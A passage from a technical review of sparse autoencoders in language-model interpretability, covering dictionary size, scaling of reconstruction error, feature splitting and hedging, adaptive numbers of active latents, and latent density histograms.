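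The second exponential depends only on k, so it is the error that remains in the formula however large n becomes. The constant ζ sets its size, and η makes it shrink slowly as k rises. Gao and colleagues had not expected to need this term, but it made their fits much better. They suggest that activations may contain some other kind of structure, or plain noise, that is very hard for an SAE to model.

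With 131,072 latents and k = 32, the two parts are 0.220 and 0.199, which add up to about 0.42. The other values in the table are calculated the same way.

| | n = 131,072 | n = 1,048,576 | n without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 32 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| k = 128 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.18 |

Making k four times larger therefore lowers the error slightly more than making the dictionary eight times larger. To reach an error of 0.34 with k at 32, an SAE would need roughly 2.4 million latents, almost 19 times the original number. The published plot of the fit does not extend to a million latents, so the values in the second column are already extrapolations. The formula also holds only for k well below d.

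The size of the language model also matters. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs with k = 32 on models of different sizes that share GPT-4's architecture and training setup. SAEs trained on larger models needed more latents to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew. A dictionary size that works well on a small model is therefore a poor guide for a large one. Because k stayed at 32, we can't tell from this experiment whether larger models represent more features in total or have more of them active on each token. Either would raise the error of an SAE with 32 active latents.

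### Why lower error does not show better latents

Gao and colleagues warn that comparing reconstruction error across dictionary sizes is unfair, because a wider SAE can pass more information through the same number of active latents. The choice of which 32 latents are active carries about 426 bits in a dictionary of 131,072 latents and about 522 bits in one of 1,048,576. With 96 more bits per token to describe the same activation vector, the wider SAE would probably reconstruct it better even if its latents were no more meaningful.

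In the extreme case, an infinitely wide SAE with k = 1 can reconstruct its inputs perfectly while explaining nothing about them. Suppose that the inputs are points on a circle of radius 1, that the latents' directions are evenly spaced around it, and that each point activates only the nearest latent. The average squared error is 0.18 with 4 latents, 0.05 with 8 and 0.006 with 24. It approaches zero as latents are added, while L0 stays at 1. But each latent stands only for a short arc of the circle, and the arcs would be the same whether or not the points represented anything, such as days of the week. (The scaling law gives an error of 0.27 for k = 1 and unlimited n, where the true minimum is zero, which is another reason not to trust it far outside the fitted range.) In 768 dimensions, covering every direction this finely would take an astronomical number of latents, but an SAE of any size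 can reduce its error to a lesser extent by making its latents narrower.

Tests that don't use reconstruction error give better evidence for wide dictionaries. Gao and colleagues measured how well the best single latent could perform each of 61 classification tasks, such as recognising the language or sentiment of a text. They also measured whether switching off one latent changed the model's predictions for only a few tokens. Both measures generally improved with dictionary size on GPT-2 Small.

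Leask and colleagues got less consistent results from their eight SAEs. The accuracy of the best single latent rose with dictionary size on some of their eight datasets but not on others. They also tested whether switching off the latents for one concept impaired a classifier for that concept without impairing classifiers for other concepts, and larger dictionaries tended to do worse. On the Qwen3 models, *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* compares dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents at the same target L0. For SAEs trained on the outputs of attention layers, which move information between tokens, the wider dictionary preserved the model's performance less reliably from layer to layer. The researchers tentatively suggest that the wider dictionary breaks stable features into smaller and less consistent pieces.

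### Splitting, new latents and combinations

Feature splitting occurs when several narrower latents in a larger SAE replace one broad latent in a small SAE. The standard example comes from Bricken and colleagues, who found a latent for base64, an encoding that turns files into strings of letters and digits. A larger SAE had three latents for this text, of which one fired on letters, one on digits and one on strings that encode ordinary ASCII text.

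Splitting need not change L0. Suppose the broad base64 latent fires on 3 tokens in 1,000, and three narrower ones replace it, each firing on a different third of those tokens. Each base64 token still activates one latent, and the densities still add up to 3 in 1,000, but the average density falls to 1 in 1,000. Reconstruction error also falls, because a direction fitted only to digits can match them more closely than one that must also fit letters.

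A larger SAE also has latents for things that the smaller one missed. To distinguish the two kinds, Leask and colleagues developed a method called stitching, in which they add a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one and check whether reconstruction improves. If it does, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked, and they call it novel. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already represented that information and now represents it twice. They call such a latent a reconstruction latent, and it has to replace its counterparts in the smaller SAE instead of joining them. Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so they sort latents by direction. On GPT-2 Small, a latent counts as novel if its cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller SAE is below 0.7.

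By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE are novel compared with the smallest, which has 768. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure", and the closest latents in the smaller SAE have a similarity of only about 0.3. Where this latent fires, the smaller SAE's error is 3.29, compared with 2.70 elsewhere. The larger SAE also does worse on these inputs, but its error rises only from 2.23 to 2.52. Adding all the novel latents to the smaller SAE cut its error by almost 10%.

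Stitching also helps explain why L0 rose and then levelled off in the GPT-2 family. Adding novel latents raises L0 because they fire in addition to the existing latents. Swapping in reconstruction latents usually lowers it because the larger SAE represents the same information with fewer active latents. L0 stays level only if the two effects roughly cancel.

Combining features lowers L0, whereas splitting alone would not. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might have six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and would need two to represent a blue square. An SAE with nine latents can have one for every combination, so it needs only one. Its reconstruction is no better, but it incurs half the sparsity penalty, so training favours it even though "blue" and "square" are the units the network uses. TopK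 has no penalty, but the incentive is similar, since a combined latent lets another of the k active latents represent something else. In Leask and colleagues' SAEs, some latents in the larger dictionaries closely resemble two or more latents in a smaller one, as a "blue square" latent would.

### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that when a dictionary is narrow, with fewer latents than there are features, the SAE tends to merge correlated features. Reconstruction error causes this merging, and an example with one latent and two features is enough to show how.

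Suppose that the features f₁ and f₂ are perpendicular directions of length 1, and that f₂ occurs only together with f₁, as "dog" might occur only together with "animal". On 30% of inputs f₁ is present alone, on 10% both are present, and on the rest neither is. The latent uses the same direction for encoding and decoding, at an angle θ from f₁ towards f₂. The error is sin²θ when f₁ is alone and 1 − sin 2θ when both are present, so the average is

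0.3 sin²θ + 0.1 (1 − sin 2θ)

A latent that represents only f₁ has θ = 0 and an average error of 0.1. The error is lowest, at 0.07, when tan 2θ = 2/3, or θ is about 17°. Training therefore moves the latent away from the correct answer, to a direction that contains 0.3 units of f₂ for every unit of f₁. The latent then adds a little "dog" to the reconstruction of every animal. For the probabilities that Chanin and colleagues used in a trained toy SAE (20% and 5%), the same calculation gives a ratio of 0.24, and they observed about a quarter.

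When f₂ occurs only alongside f₁, a sparsity penalty does not stop the latent from mixing in f₂, because the mixing doesn't make the latent fire more often. When f₂ could also occur alone but was more likely alongside f₁, a strong L1 penalty did remove the mixing, because a mixed latent would have fired on additional inputs. When the features tended not to occur together, the latent acquired a negative component of f₂, and the penalty again made no difference. When the features were independent, the latent contained no f₂. With a second latent, the SAE learned both of the correlated features correctly.

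The correct feature directions in a real language model are unknown, so Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging indirectly. They added 64 latents to a trained SAE and trained it on another 250 million tokens, alongside a copy without the additions. If an old latent had been carrying part of a feature that now has its own latent, it should lose that part, which would change its direction along the new latent's direction. They averaged the size of this change over all the old latents and subtracted the value expected from 64 random directions. On Gemma 2 2B, the result was much higher in SAEs with 4,096 or fewer latents than in wider ones, and it was still above zero at 65,536, the widest they tried. Varying L0 between about 5 and 200 had much less effect, although very low values seemed to make hedging worse in BatchTopK SAEs.

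The way hedging is measured may explain part of its decline with width. Adding 64 latents to an SAE with 128 enlarges it by half, and most of the old latents could lose part of what they represent to the new ones. In an SAE with 65,536 latents, few of the old ones are likely to be related to the 64 new ones, and the rest pull the average towards zero. This curve is therefore weaker evidence of how quickly hedging fades than the toy models are that it happens.

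Individual cases of hedging can also be hard to tell apart from splitting. In one test, Chanin and colleagues added a single latent, which came to fire on links to CSS style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most in the new latent's direction fires on "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for such links. They interpret the change as hedging being undone, but one could equally say that a broad latent had split. Which description is right depends on whether the old latent's mixed direction was a mistake or a legitimate coarser concept, and that depends on which features the language model really has.

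Widening the dictionary reduces hedging but worsens feature absorption, in which a general latent stops firing on some of the inputs it should cover because a more specific latent fires instead.

### Features that form a continuum

Some features span more than one dimension, unlike the single, present-or-absent directions discussed so far. For example, the SAE latents that represent the days of the week in GPT-2 form a ring in activation space, matching the weekly cycle. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) ask what a larger dictionary does with such a feature, which they call a feature manifold. They worry that the SAE will use its extra latents to cover the ring in ever shorter arcs, as in the k = 1 example above, instead of learning new features.

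One model of SAE training treats it as dividing N latents among features. Feature i is present in a fraction pᵢ of inputs and, if it has nᵢ latents, contributes a loss of L(nᵢ) whenever it is present. The best division minimizes the sum of pᵢL(nᵢ). If every feature is a single direction, each can use only one latent, so the SAE learns the N most common features, and each extra latent adds one more.

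For manifolds, they assume that the loss falls gradually as nᵢ^(−β). They also assume that the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as i^−(1+α), so a larger α means that rare features are rarer. At the best division, one more latent must be worth the same on every feature that has any. The gain from one more latent on feature i is proportional to pᵢnᵢ^−(1+β), which gives

nᵢ ∝ i^−(1+α)/(1+β)

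If α is smaller than β, the number of features learned grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller than α, the most common features take up a fixed share of the dictionary at any size, and the number of features learned grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). For example, if α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, it grows as N^0.7, so making the dictionary ten times larger yields only five times as many features. In one simulation with β far below α, an SAE with 100 million latents learned just 3 million features, even though only the most common feature was a manifold.

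Whether this happens in practice depends on α and β, which are both unknown. To estimate β, Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial manifolds. On a circle, the loss kept falling as latents were added, until there were dozens. On spheres in six to eight dimensions, it was still falling at 10,000 latents, with β at about 0.05. Every point on these manifolds was the same distance from the centre. When the distance varied between 0.5 and 2, extra latents stopped helping after about two per dimension, one for each direction along each axis.

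A likely reason is that a latent's threshold no longer defines a fixed arc, because the angle it covers depends on a point's distance from the origin. A latent that fires when its pre-activation exceeds 0.9 fires within 26° of its direction for points at distance 1, within 63° at distance 2, and never at distance 0.5. Features in real networks do vary in strength, and Michaud and colleagues think this is probably the best argument that tiling is not a serious problem.

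Their estimates of α are shakier. They sorted the latents of two Gemma Scope SAEs by how often they fire and found that the rates fall with slopes of −0.57 and −0.74 on logarithmic axes, which they take to suggest an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But their formula makes the slope −(1 + α), so α would be negative, which would put these SAEs in the harmless case. They also note that the firing rates of latents may not match the frequencies of features, because tiling would change how often latents fire. Another estimate, which they call highly speculative, uses the rate at which language models improve with size and gives an α between 0.07 and 0.34. That range is above the β of the hollow spheres, which would suggest the harmful case.

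A more direct test for tiling is to look for latents with nearly identical decoder directions, as latents covering neighbouring pieces of one manifold should have. Few latents in the Gemma Scope SAEs have such a close neighbour. Some of these SAEs have between 10 and 100 latents with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour, but in the one that Michaud and colleagues examined, the neighbour was always dead. Many of the surviving latents fire on single digits or letters, and the researchers wonder whether the SAE began to tile a manifold there before one latent of each pair died. An SAE trained on an image-recognition network had many more close neighbours. These could be tiles or duplicates, which an L1 penalty does little to discourage. Michaud and colleagues leave the question open, but the evidence from language models so far is mostly against large-scale tiling.

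### Is any dictionary size the right one?

Leask and colleagues dispute Bricken and colleagues' conjecture that a large enough SAE might find a network's true features. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones), and they argue that no dictionary size yields such a set. The novel latents show that small SAEs are incomplete, and Leask and colleagues argue that large ones are not atomic.

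To test the second claim, they trained a meta-SAE, an SAE whose inputs are the decoder directions of another SAE. It had 2,304 latents and used about 4 of them to reconstruct each of 49,152 directions from a GPT-2 SAE. It reconstructed the direction for Albert Einstein as a sum of parts that include science, famous people, German and words starting with a capital E. To check such decompositions, they gave a language model descriptions of the parts and asked which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents, which supports the idea that large SAEs combine what small ones represent separately.

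However, the decompositions account for only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. The remaining 45% could include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists, in which case the network may well have a separate feature for him close to related ones. Shared parts show that latents are related, but not that they consist only of those parts. Uniqueness holds up fairly well among SAEs of the same size, where 94% of latents had a close match in another SAE. Leask and colleagues also acknowledge that they studied only two language models and no very large SAEs.

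*Feature Hedging* makes the opposite assumption, that there is a definite set of true features and that an SAE with too few latents for them will distort the ones it learns. This implies that there is a right size in principle, though Chanin and colleagues believe that existing SAEs are smaller than that. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist at all. For practical work, they recommend trying several widths and keeping the one that does best on the task.

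## How many latents are active in practice, and do some inputs need more?

Most published SAEs have tens of active latents per token, and some have a few hundred. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that most SAEs on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, have an L0 below 100, which they consider too low.

The table gives figures for several SAEs from 2024 to 2026. The active share is the same as the mean density.

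| SAE | Model | Dictionary size | L0 | Type of figure | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues, narrowest | Claude 3 Sonnet | about 1 million | below 300 | measured | below 0.03% |
| Templeton and colleagues, widest | Claude 3 Sonnet | about 34 million | below 300 | measured | below 0.0009% |
| Llama Scope, narrow | Llama-3.1-8B | about 32,000 | 50 | set in training | 0.15% |
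| Llama Scope, wide | Llama-3.1-8B | about 128,000 | 50 | set in training | 0.04% |
| JumpReLU SAE tested by Yin and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | 65,536 | 86 | measured | 0.13% |
| Gemma Scope 2, "small" L0 | Gemma 3 | about 16,000 | 10–20 | target | 0.06–0.12% |
| Gemma Scope 2, "big" L0 | Gemma 3 | about 16,000 | 60–150 | target | 0.4–0.9% |
| Gemma Scope 2, "big" L0 | Gemma 3 | about 262,000 | 60–150 | target | 0.02–0.06% |
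| Du and colleagues | text-to-speech model | 4,096 | 32 | set in training | 0.78% |

Gemma Scope 2 is Google DeepMind's set of SAEs for its Gemma 3 language models. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) quotes its L0 ranges from the public model cards. A "medium" range of 30 to 60 is also available, but only for some layers. Across the table, the share of latents that are active varies almost a thousandfold while L0 varies only about thirtyfold, so practitioners evidently don't raise L0 in proportion to dictionary size.

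The measured L0 can differ from the target. In *SoftSAE*, Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026) trained BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with k between 20 and 320, and the measured L0 was 3% to 6% below k. They also trained BatchTopK SAEs on CLIP, a network that turns images and captions into vectors, with k between 60 and 260, and there L0 was 3% to 9% above k. They trained the CLIP SAEs on one image collection and evaluated them on another, which may explain the excess, because the fixed threshold that replaces BatchTopK after training does not hold L0 constant on new data.

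It is hard to tell from released SAEs how L0 would vary between layers if nobody controlled it. Llama Scope has 50 active latents at every layer, and Gemma Scope 2 uses the same target L0 ranges at every layer. If one layer represents more than another, the difference will therefore appear mostly in reconstruction error.

### Dividing a fixed total among tokens

TopK gives every token the same number of active latents. Ayonrinde (2024), in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, treats this as one of several ways to allocate a fixed total of token-latent matches within a training batch. A match means that a particular latent is active on a particular token.

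Mutual Choice allocates active latents among tokens in nearly the same way as BatchTopK, which other researchers developed at about the same time. Feature Choice activates each latent on a set number of tokens, choosing those where its pre-activation is largest. Both let the number of active latents vary between tokens, but Feature Choice also fixes how often each latent fires.

Giving every latent the same quota works badly. Ayonrinde found that the densities of latents in OpenAI's public SAEs closely follow Zipf's law: a few latents are very common and most are rare, like words in a language. Feature Choice therefore makes the quota of the i-th most common latent proportional to 1/(i + 6.8). Compared with equal quotas, this raised by more than 10% the share of the language model's performance that survives when the SAE's output replaces the original activation.

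An SAE with 6,144 latents has an L0 of about 49 if 0.8% of them are active on an average token. Ayonrinde's batches contain 1,536 tokens, so the budget is about 75,500 matches between tokens and latents. Equal quotas would let each latent fire on 12 tokens per batch. Under the Zipf formula, the most common latent fires on about 1,440 of the 1,536 tokens, the hundredth most common on 105 and the least common on one.

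Ayonrinde tested both methods on GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries 4 to 32 times as wide as the activation vector. Both preserved more of the language model's performance than ReLU and TopK SAEs at the same L0. It isn't clear how much of this improvement came from letting the count vary, because the new methods also had fewer dead latents, which Ayonrinde suggests also helped. Training lasted 10,000 steps, or about 15 million tokens, compared with the 300 million that Leask and colleagues used on the same model.

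Ayonrinde also published a distribution of active latents per token, which has two peaks. Most tokens lie around the higher peak. The lower one, at about 10 latents, comes from the special token that marks the beginning of a text. This token's activation vector is always the same, so a single latent could in principle reconstruct it. Since about 10 are active anyway, the number of active latents is not simply the number of things the input contains.

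Ayonrinde expects an SAE to benefit from using fewer latents on this token and more on difficult ones. But the benefit from this token alone must be small. If every 64-token passage starts with it, using 10 latents there instead of 49 frees 39 for the other 63 tokens, or about 0.6 each.

### Adding latents until the lengths match

In *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025) base the number of active latents on the length of the input activation vector. Their rule, which uses a quantity they call approximate feature activation, adds latents in order of size until the length of the vector of latent values approaches that of the input.

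The reason lies in the squared length of the decoder's sum. When every decoder direction has length 1, it is

‖Dz‖² = Σᵢ zᵢ² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ zᵢzⱼ(Dᵢ·Dⱼ)

If the directions are nearly perpendicular, the second sum is close to zero, and the squared length of the reconstruction is roughly the sum of the squared latent values. If we ignore the offset b, a good reconstruction has about the same length as the input, so the rule stops adding latents once the two lengths match. If an input has length 10 and its largest latent values are 8, 5, 3 and 1.4, their squares add up to almost 100, the input's squared length, so four latents are enough. If all its latent values are 2, it needs 25 latents. The count therefore depends on how evenly the input's squared length is spread over the latents.

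The approximation becomes less reliable as more latents are active, because the second sum has a term for every pair. With 50 equally strong latents whose directions overlap by only 0.02 on average, the second sum is almost as large as the first. The reconstruction would then have nearly twice the intended squared length, unless training adjusted the latents to compensate.

### Choosing k from a complexity score

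In *AdaptiveK*, Yao, Zhang and Du (2025) choose k according to how complex a text is. They had GPT-4.1-mini score the complexity of 250,000 passages for training and 10,000 for testing, on a scale from 0 to 10. They told it to weight conceptual density at 25%, vocabulary and sentence structure at 20% each, specialised knowledge at 15%, and logical structure and dependence on outside context at 10% each. They then trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activation vector's entries, to predict the score from a passage's last token.

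On Pythia-70M, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.72 with the scores, about the same as two nonlinear methods. Yao and colleagues conclude that language models represent complexity as a linear direction. The probe might also be detecting genre, because a model that represents "physics paper" and "children's story" already has most of the information needed to predict such a score.

A sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, converts the predicted score c into k. With the default settings, it is

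k = 20 + 300 / (1 + e^(−6(c/10 − 0.5)))

A score of 0 gives 34 latents, a score of 5 gives 170, and a score of 10 gives 306. The SAE keeps up to that many of the largest pre-activations. For most of training, Yao and colleagues hold the probe fixed and train only the SAE. During the last tenth, they train both together, with a penalty for moving the probe far from its original weights.

AdaptiveK had lower reconstruction error at the same L0 than seven other kinds of SAE, including TopK, BatchTopK and Gated SAEs, on all eight language models tested, which had between 70 million and 14 billion parameters. All the SAEs had 16,384 latents. AdaptiveK also needs only one training run, whereas the other methods need one for each sparsity setting. But the practitioner still has to choose the range of k. Raising its upper limit from 320 to 640 almost doubled the average k, from 214 to 415.

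The main weakness of these results is that the SAEs were trained so little. Yao and colleagues used only the last token of each passage, so each SAE was trained on just 250,000 activation vectors, or about 122 batches. On Gemma 2 2B, AdaptiveK explained 74% of the variance in the activations with an average of 214 active latents. Stępień and colleagues trained a TopK SAE of the same width on the same model for about 146,000 steps, and it explained 83% with only 20 active latents. The two teams used different text and may have used different layers, but the size of the gap suggests that none of the SAEs in the AdaptiveK comparison was close to fully trained. AdaptiveK may learn faster than the alternatives but perform no better once all of them are fully trained.

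### Learning k without labels

SoftSAE learns from the reconstruction error how many latents to use, without complexity scores. A small network with one hidden layer takes the activation vector as input and outputs a number k̂ between 0 and an upper limit, which Stępień and colleagues set to twice the intended average. The SAE then keeps the k̂ largest latents.

The reconstruction error has no useful gradient with respect to k̂, so during training SoftSAE multiplies each latent by a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights sum to k̂. If k̂ is 1.5, for example, three latents might have weights of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. A small increase in k̂ raises the weights slightly, which gives training a usable gradient.

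To stop k̂ from rising on every input, the loss includes a penalty on its average k̄ when it approaches or exceeds the budget k:

S = (1/β) ln(1 + e^(β(k̄ − k)))

Stępień and colleagues used β = 5. At that value, the slope of S is almost 0 when the average is one latent below the budget, ½ at the budget, and almost 1 one latent above it. The penalty applies only to the average, so one input can use more latents if others use fewer.

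Soft weights let the SAE pass information through many latents with tiny weights. Stępień and colleagues prevent this near the end of training by freezing the small network and switching to an ordinary TopK rule with k̂ rounded to a whole number.

SoftSAE was trained on CLIP's image vectors with 4,096 latents, and on one layer of Gemma 2 2B with 16,384. On Gemma, its reconstruction was slightly worse than BatchTopK's: at an L0 of 302, it left 8.0% of the variance unexplained, compared with 7.2% for BatchTopK. On CLIP, it reconstructed about as well as TopK at low L0 and slightly worse at high L0. With 223 active latents, it explained 96.8% of the variance, while TopK explained 97.0% with 220.

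SoftSAE did better on some tests of individual latents when L0 was high. At a target L0 of 320 on Gemma, it had less feature absorption than TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs (Matryoshka SAEs train nested dictionaries of increasing size). At a target of 20, it had more absorption than TopK. It also took about 6 hours to train on Gemma, compared with 2.5 hours for the others.

### Do complex inputs need more latents?

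Yao and colleagues report that k rises with the complexity of the text, but their formula guarantees this. The SAE does not influence k during most of training, and k would rise with the predicted score even if complex texts were easier to reconstruct. Their finding confirms only that the probe predicts GPT-4.1-mini's complexity scores reasonably well.

Making k depend more strongly on a text's complexity score barely improved reconstruction when Yao and colleagues tested it on Gemma 2 2B by varying the steepness of the sigmoid. With a shallow curve, k ranged from 143 to 225 and averaged 188, and the SAE explained 73.8% of the variance. With a steep curve, k ranged from 58 to 315 and averaged 232, and the SAE explained 74.2%. The increase of 44 in the average should have added about 1 percentage point by itself, since raising the average from 214 to 313 in their other experiments added 2.5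 points.

These differences are small, and the reported figures are not entirely consistent. For what appears to be the same setting, Yao and colleagues give 74.3% in one comparison and 80% in another. Still, the experiment provides no evidence that complexity scores are a good basis for choosing k. A fairer test would compare AdaptiveK with the same SAE after shuffling the scores between texts, which would remove only the link between k and each text's complexity.

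The number of active latents also depends little on how much of a passage the model has processed. On Gemma 2 9B, AdaptiveK assigned an average of 267 latents at the 10th token and 290 at the 1,000th. Either a text's complexity is largely apparent after ten tokens, or the probe responds to something other than complexity.

SoftSAE provides better evidence that complexity matters, because it had no labels for complexity. The images with the highest k̂ mostly contain text or several objects, while those with the lowest usually show one object against a plain background. When Stępień and colleagues blurred, cropped or painted over parts of complex images, k̂ fell. Covering parts with black rectangles lowered it less, and they suspect that the network treats the sharp edges as information. However, they judged complexity by looking at examples and did not compare k̂ with human ratings. Many of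 the images with the lowest k̂ show birds, which might mean that bird images are simple or only that the SAE has especially good latents for them.

The gain from letting some inputs use more latents looks modest so far, even if those inputs do benefit. In Stępień and colleagues' experiments on Gemma, BatchTopK explained as much variance as TopK, or slightly more, with 3% to 6% fewer active latents. SoftSAE, which uses a separate network to choose the count, didn't match TopK. A better way to allocate latents might achieve more.

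An input can also activate many latents because the dictionary fits it poorly, even if the input is simple. Suppose a rare language has its own direction in the network but no latent in the SAE. The SAE must approximate this direction with latents for other features. If ten mutually perpendicular latents each have a cosine similarity of 0.2 with it, together they account for only 10 × 0.2² = 40% of its squared length. This single feature would add ten latents to the count and still be badly reconstructed. Random noise in the activation can have the same effect, because the dictionary has no latent for it either.

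A high count may also result from the length of the activation vector. In an SAE with a fixed threshold and no additional encoder offset, doubling x − b doubles every pre-activation, so more latents exceed the threshold even though the vector's direction hasn't changed. Ayonrinde avoided this by scaling all inputs to length 1. Before taking a high count as a sign of rich content, a researcher should check the reconstruction error, the vector's length and how common such text was in the SAE's training data.

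### How adjectives remove latents

If the active latents were a list of an input's contents, adding a detail to the input should add latents and leave the existing ones active, since a yellow shovel is still a shovel. Bolik and colleagues tested this with 200 nouns, each with five adjectives that suit it. They placed each noun in the sentence "This is a …", added its adjectives one at a time, and recorded which latents were active on the noun in each version.

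Typically, 20% to 60% of the latents active on a noun alone, such as "shovel", were inactive when adjectives such as "yellow", "old" or "large" were added. The losses grew with each adjective and were often greater in later layers. Bolik and colleagues found broadly the same pattern in Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and in GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

A TopK SAE cannot pass this test, because k is fixed and every new latent has to replace an old one. But most of the SAEs in the study have no fixed count per token, so a fixed k cannot fully explain the result. SAEs can combine features in some settings. When Bolik and colleagues trained SAEs on synthetic data with known features, the latents active on two features together closely matched those active on each feature separately, provided the SAE was wide enough. However, those features occurred independently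 and always had the same strength. "Yellow" and "shovel" may interact in a language model in ways that the synthetic features could not.

To find out what happens to the lost latents, Bolik and colleagues applied the same SAE to earlier layers. In the middle of the network, about 60% of the latents lost at a given layer had been active at an earlier one, usually on the noun itself. The model may therefore have already finished using this information. This evidence is indirect because the SAE was trained on a different layer from the ones it was applied to.

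Among the lost latents that had been active earlier, about 80% had a pre-activation near zero on the noun, and only a few had a strongly negative one. For JumpReLU SAEs, "near zero" includes any value between the latent's threshold and the same distance below zero. Some latents may therefore have switched off after only a slight change in the activation, in which case counting latents as on or off would exaggerate how much the representation had changed.

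Bolik and colleagues find two other explanations insufficient. They argue that interference from the added adjective is unlikely to cause losses this large. If feature absorption were the main cause, Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to reduce it, should lose noticeably fewer latents, but they do not.

Some of the losses may be correct, because the activation on "shovel" represents more than the properties of a shovel, including grammar and possible next words. For example, a latent for nouns that directly follow "a" should switch off when an adjective comes between them. The 20% to 60% is therefore not an error rate, and the test is too strict if only the latents about shovels are expected to remain.

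The active set still carries information about meaning. When Bolik and colleagues grouped 30,000 short texts by how many active latents they shared, many of the groups had a recognisable subject, such as political conferences. But the overlap between active sets matched human categories no better than a direct comparison of the activation vectors. The overlap also had almost no correlation with people's ratings of how typical an example is of its category (for example, a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin).

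An active latent is better evidence of what the model represents than an inactive one. If a latent for tools fires on "shovel" but not on "yellow shovel", the model may still represent the shovel as a tool. The latent may be just below its threshold, or it may have been active a few layers earlier. Researchers who compare two prompts by listing the latents that differ should check the pre-activations and neighbouring layers before concluding that the model doesn't represent a concept in one of the prompts.

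## What does it mean when a latent fires on a large share of inputs?

The 32 active latents on a token may include several that fire on a third or half of all tokens. We learn little about a token from finding one of these latents active. If a latent has a density of 50%, meaning it fires on half of all tokens, finding it active narrows down the input by a factor of two (one bit), compared with a factor of about 385 (8.6 bits) for a latent with a density of 0.26%. Researchers disagree about whether dense latents result from a fault in the training method or reflect something the network represents on most tokens.

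### Reading a density histogram

Researchers usually look for dense latents in a histogram of activation densities. Densities within one SAE can range from 0.0001% to nearly 100%, so a linear axis with 100 bars would put almost every latent in the first bar. The histogram therefore uses a logarithmic axis, where −1 means a density of 10%, −2 means 1% and −3 means 0.1%.

The table describes a made-up SAE with 12,288 latents and an L0 of 32. The average densities in its rows are 30%, 3%, 0.3%, 0.03% and 0.003%, from top to bottom.

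| Density | Position on the axis | Number of latents | Share of latents | Contribution to L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 10% | right of −1 | 30 | 0.2% | 9.0 |
| 1% to 10% | −2 to −1 | 300 | 2.4% | 9.0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | −3 to −2 | 3,950 | 32.1% | 11.9 |
| 0.01% to 0.1% | −4 to −3 | 7,000 | 57.0% | 2.1 |
| below 0.01% | left of −4 | 1,008 | 8.2% | 0.03 |

In this histogram, 89% of the latents lie between −4 and −2. The dense tail on the right is easy to overlook because it contains only 30 latents, but they produce 28% of all activations. The height of a bar shows how many latents it contains, and multiplying that number by their density gives their contribution to L0.

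The rare tail on the left sometimes forms a separate peak. In *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper*, Nanda's replication of Bricken and colleagues, the rare latents that make up over half of the dictionary lie in a distinct cluster below −4. This cluster contributes very little, since removing it lowered the share of the language model's performance that the SAE preserves only from 92% to 91%. One commenter suggested that these latents were dying and that training had stopped before they died completely. However, Nanda saw their densities drift upwards late in training, which doesn't fit that explanation well.

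The left end of the histogram, like the count of dead latents, depends on how much text the researcher used. Latents that never fire have no position on the axis because zero has no logarithm, so the researcher has to choose where to plot them. Nanda's plot shows them as a spike at −6.5. The dense tail is much easier to measure, and a few thousand tokens from varied texts are enough to find it.

### Latents that are distributed like words

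If latent densities follow Zipf's law, as Ayonrinde found, the r-th most common latent has a density of c/r, where c is a constant, and c/p latents have a density above p. On a histogram of log10 density, each one-unit interval therefore contains ten times as many latents as the interval to its right, and all these intervals contribute equally to L0. The bars keep rising to the left until there are no more latents in the dictionary. A histogram with most of its latents in a rounded hump has fewer rare latents than Zipf's law predicts.

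More recent evidence supports Zipf's law only roughly. In *Latent Terms*, Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents and k = 16 on models that turn texts into vectors for search, then counted how often each latent occurred in a large collection of web passages. A few latents were extremely common, and the frequencies of the rest fell less steeply than those of English words. Clavié and colleagues call the distribution Zipfian in nature but not a perfect fit.

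A latent's density, the share of tokens it fires on, cannot be exactly c/rank for every latent. The densities must add up to 16, the average number of latents active per token. With 32,768 latents, this requires c = 1.46, so the most common latent would have to fire on 146% of tokens. The curve must therefore flatten among the highest-ranked latents, which are the dense ones.

Very common latents did little harm when Clavié and colleagues treated latents as words in a search engine. They ranked documents with BM25, a standard search formula that gives less weight to terms found in many documents, so these latents counted for about as little as "the" and "of". The search engine slightly outperformed the usual comparison of vectors for one model and clearly outperformed it for another.

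### Different densities at the same L0

Two SAEs with the same L0 and dictionary size have the same mean density, but their density histograms can differ in shape. In *Features that Make a Difference*, Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) compared three methods on GPT-2 Small at an L0 of 32. The first was TopK. The second, which they introduced, also keeps k latents but favours those with a large estimated effect on the language model's next-token loss. The third was end-to-end training, which trains the SAE to preserve the language model's predictions instead of the activation vector. They counted a latent as dead if it did not fire for five batches.

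| Method | Median density | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based selection | 0.24% | 34% |
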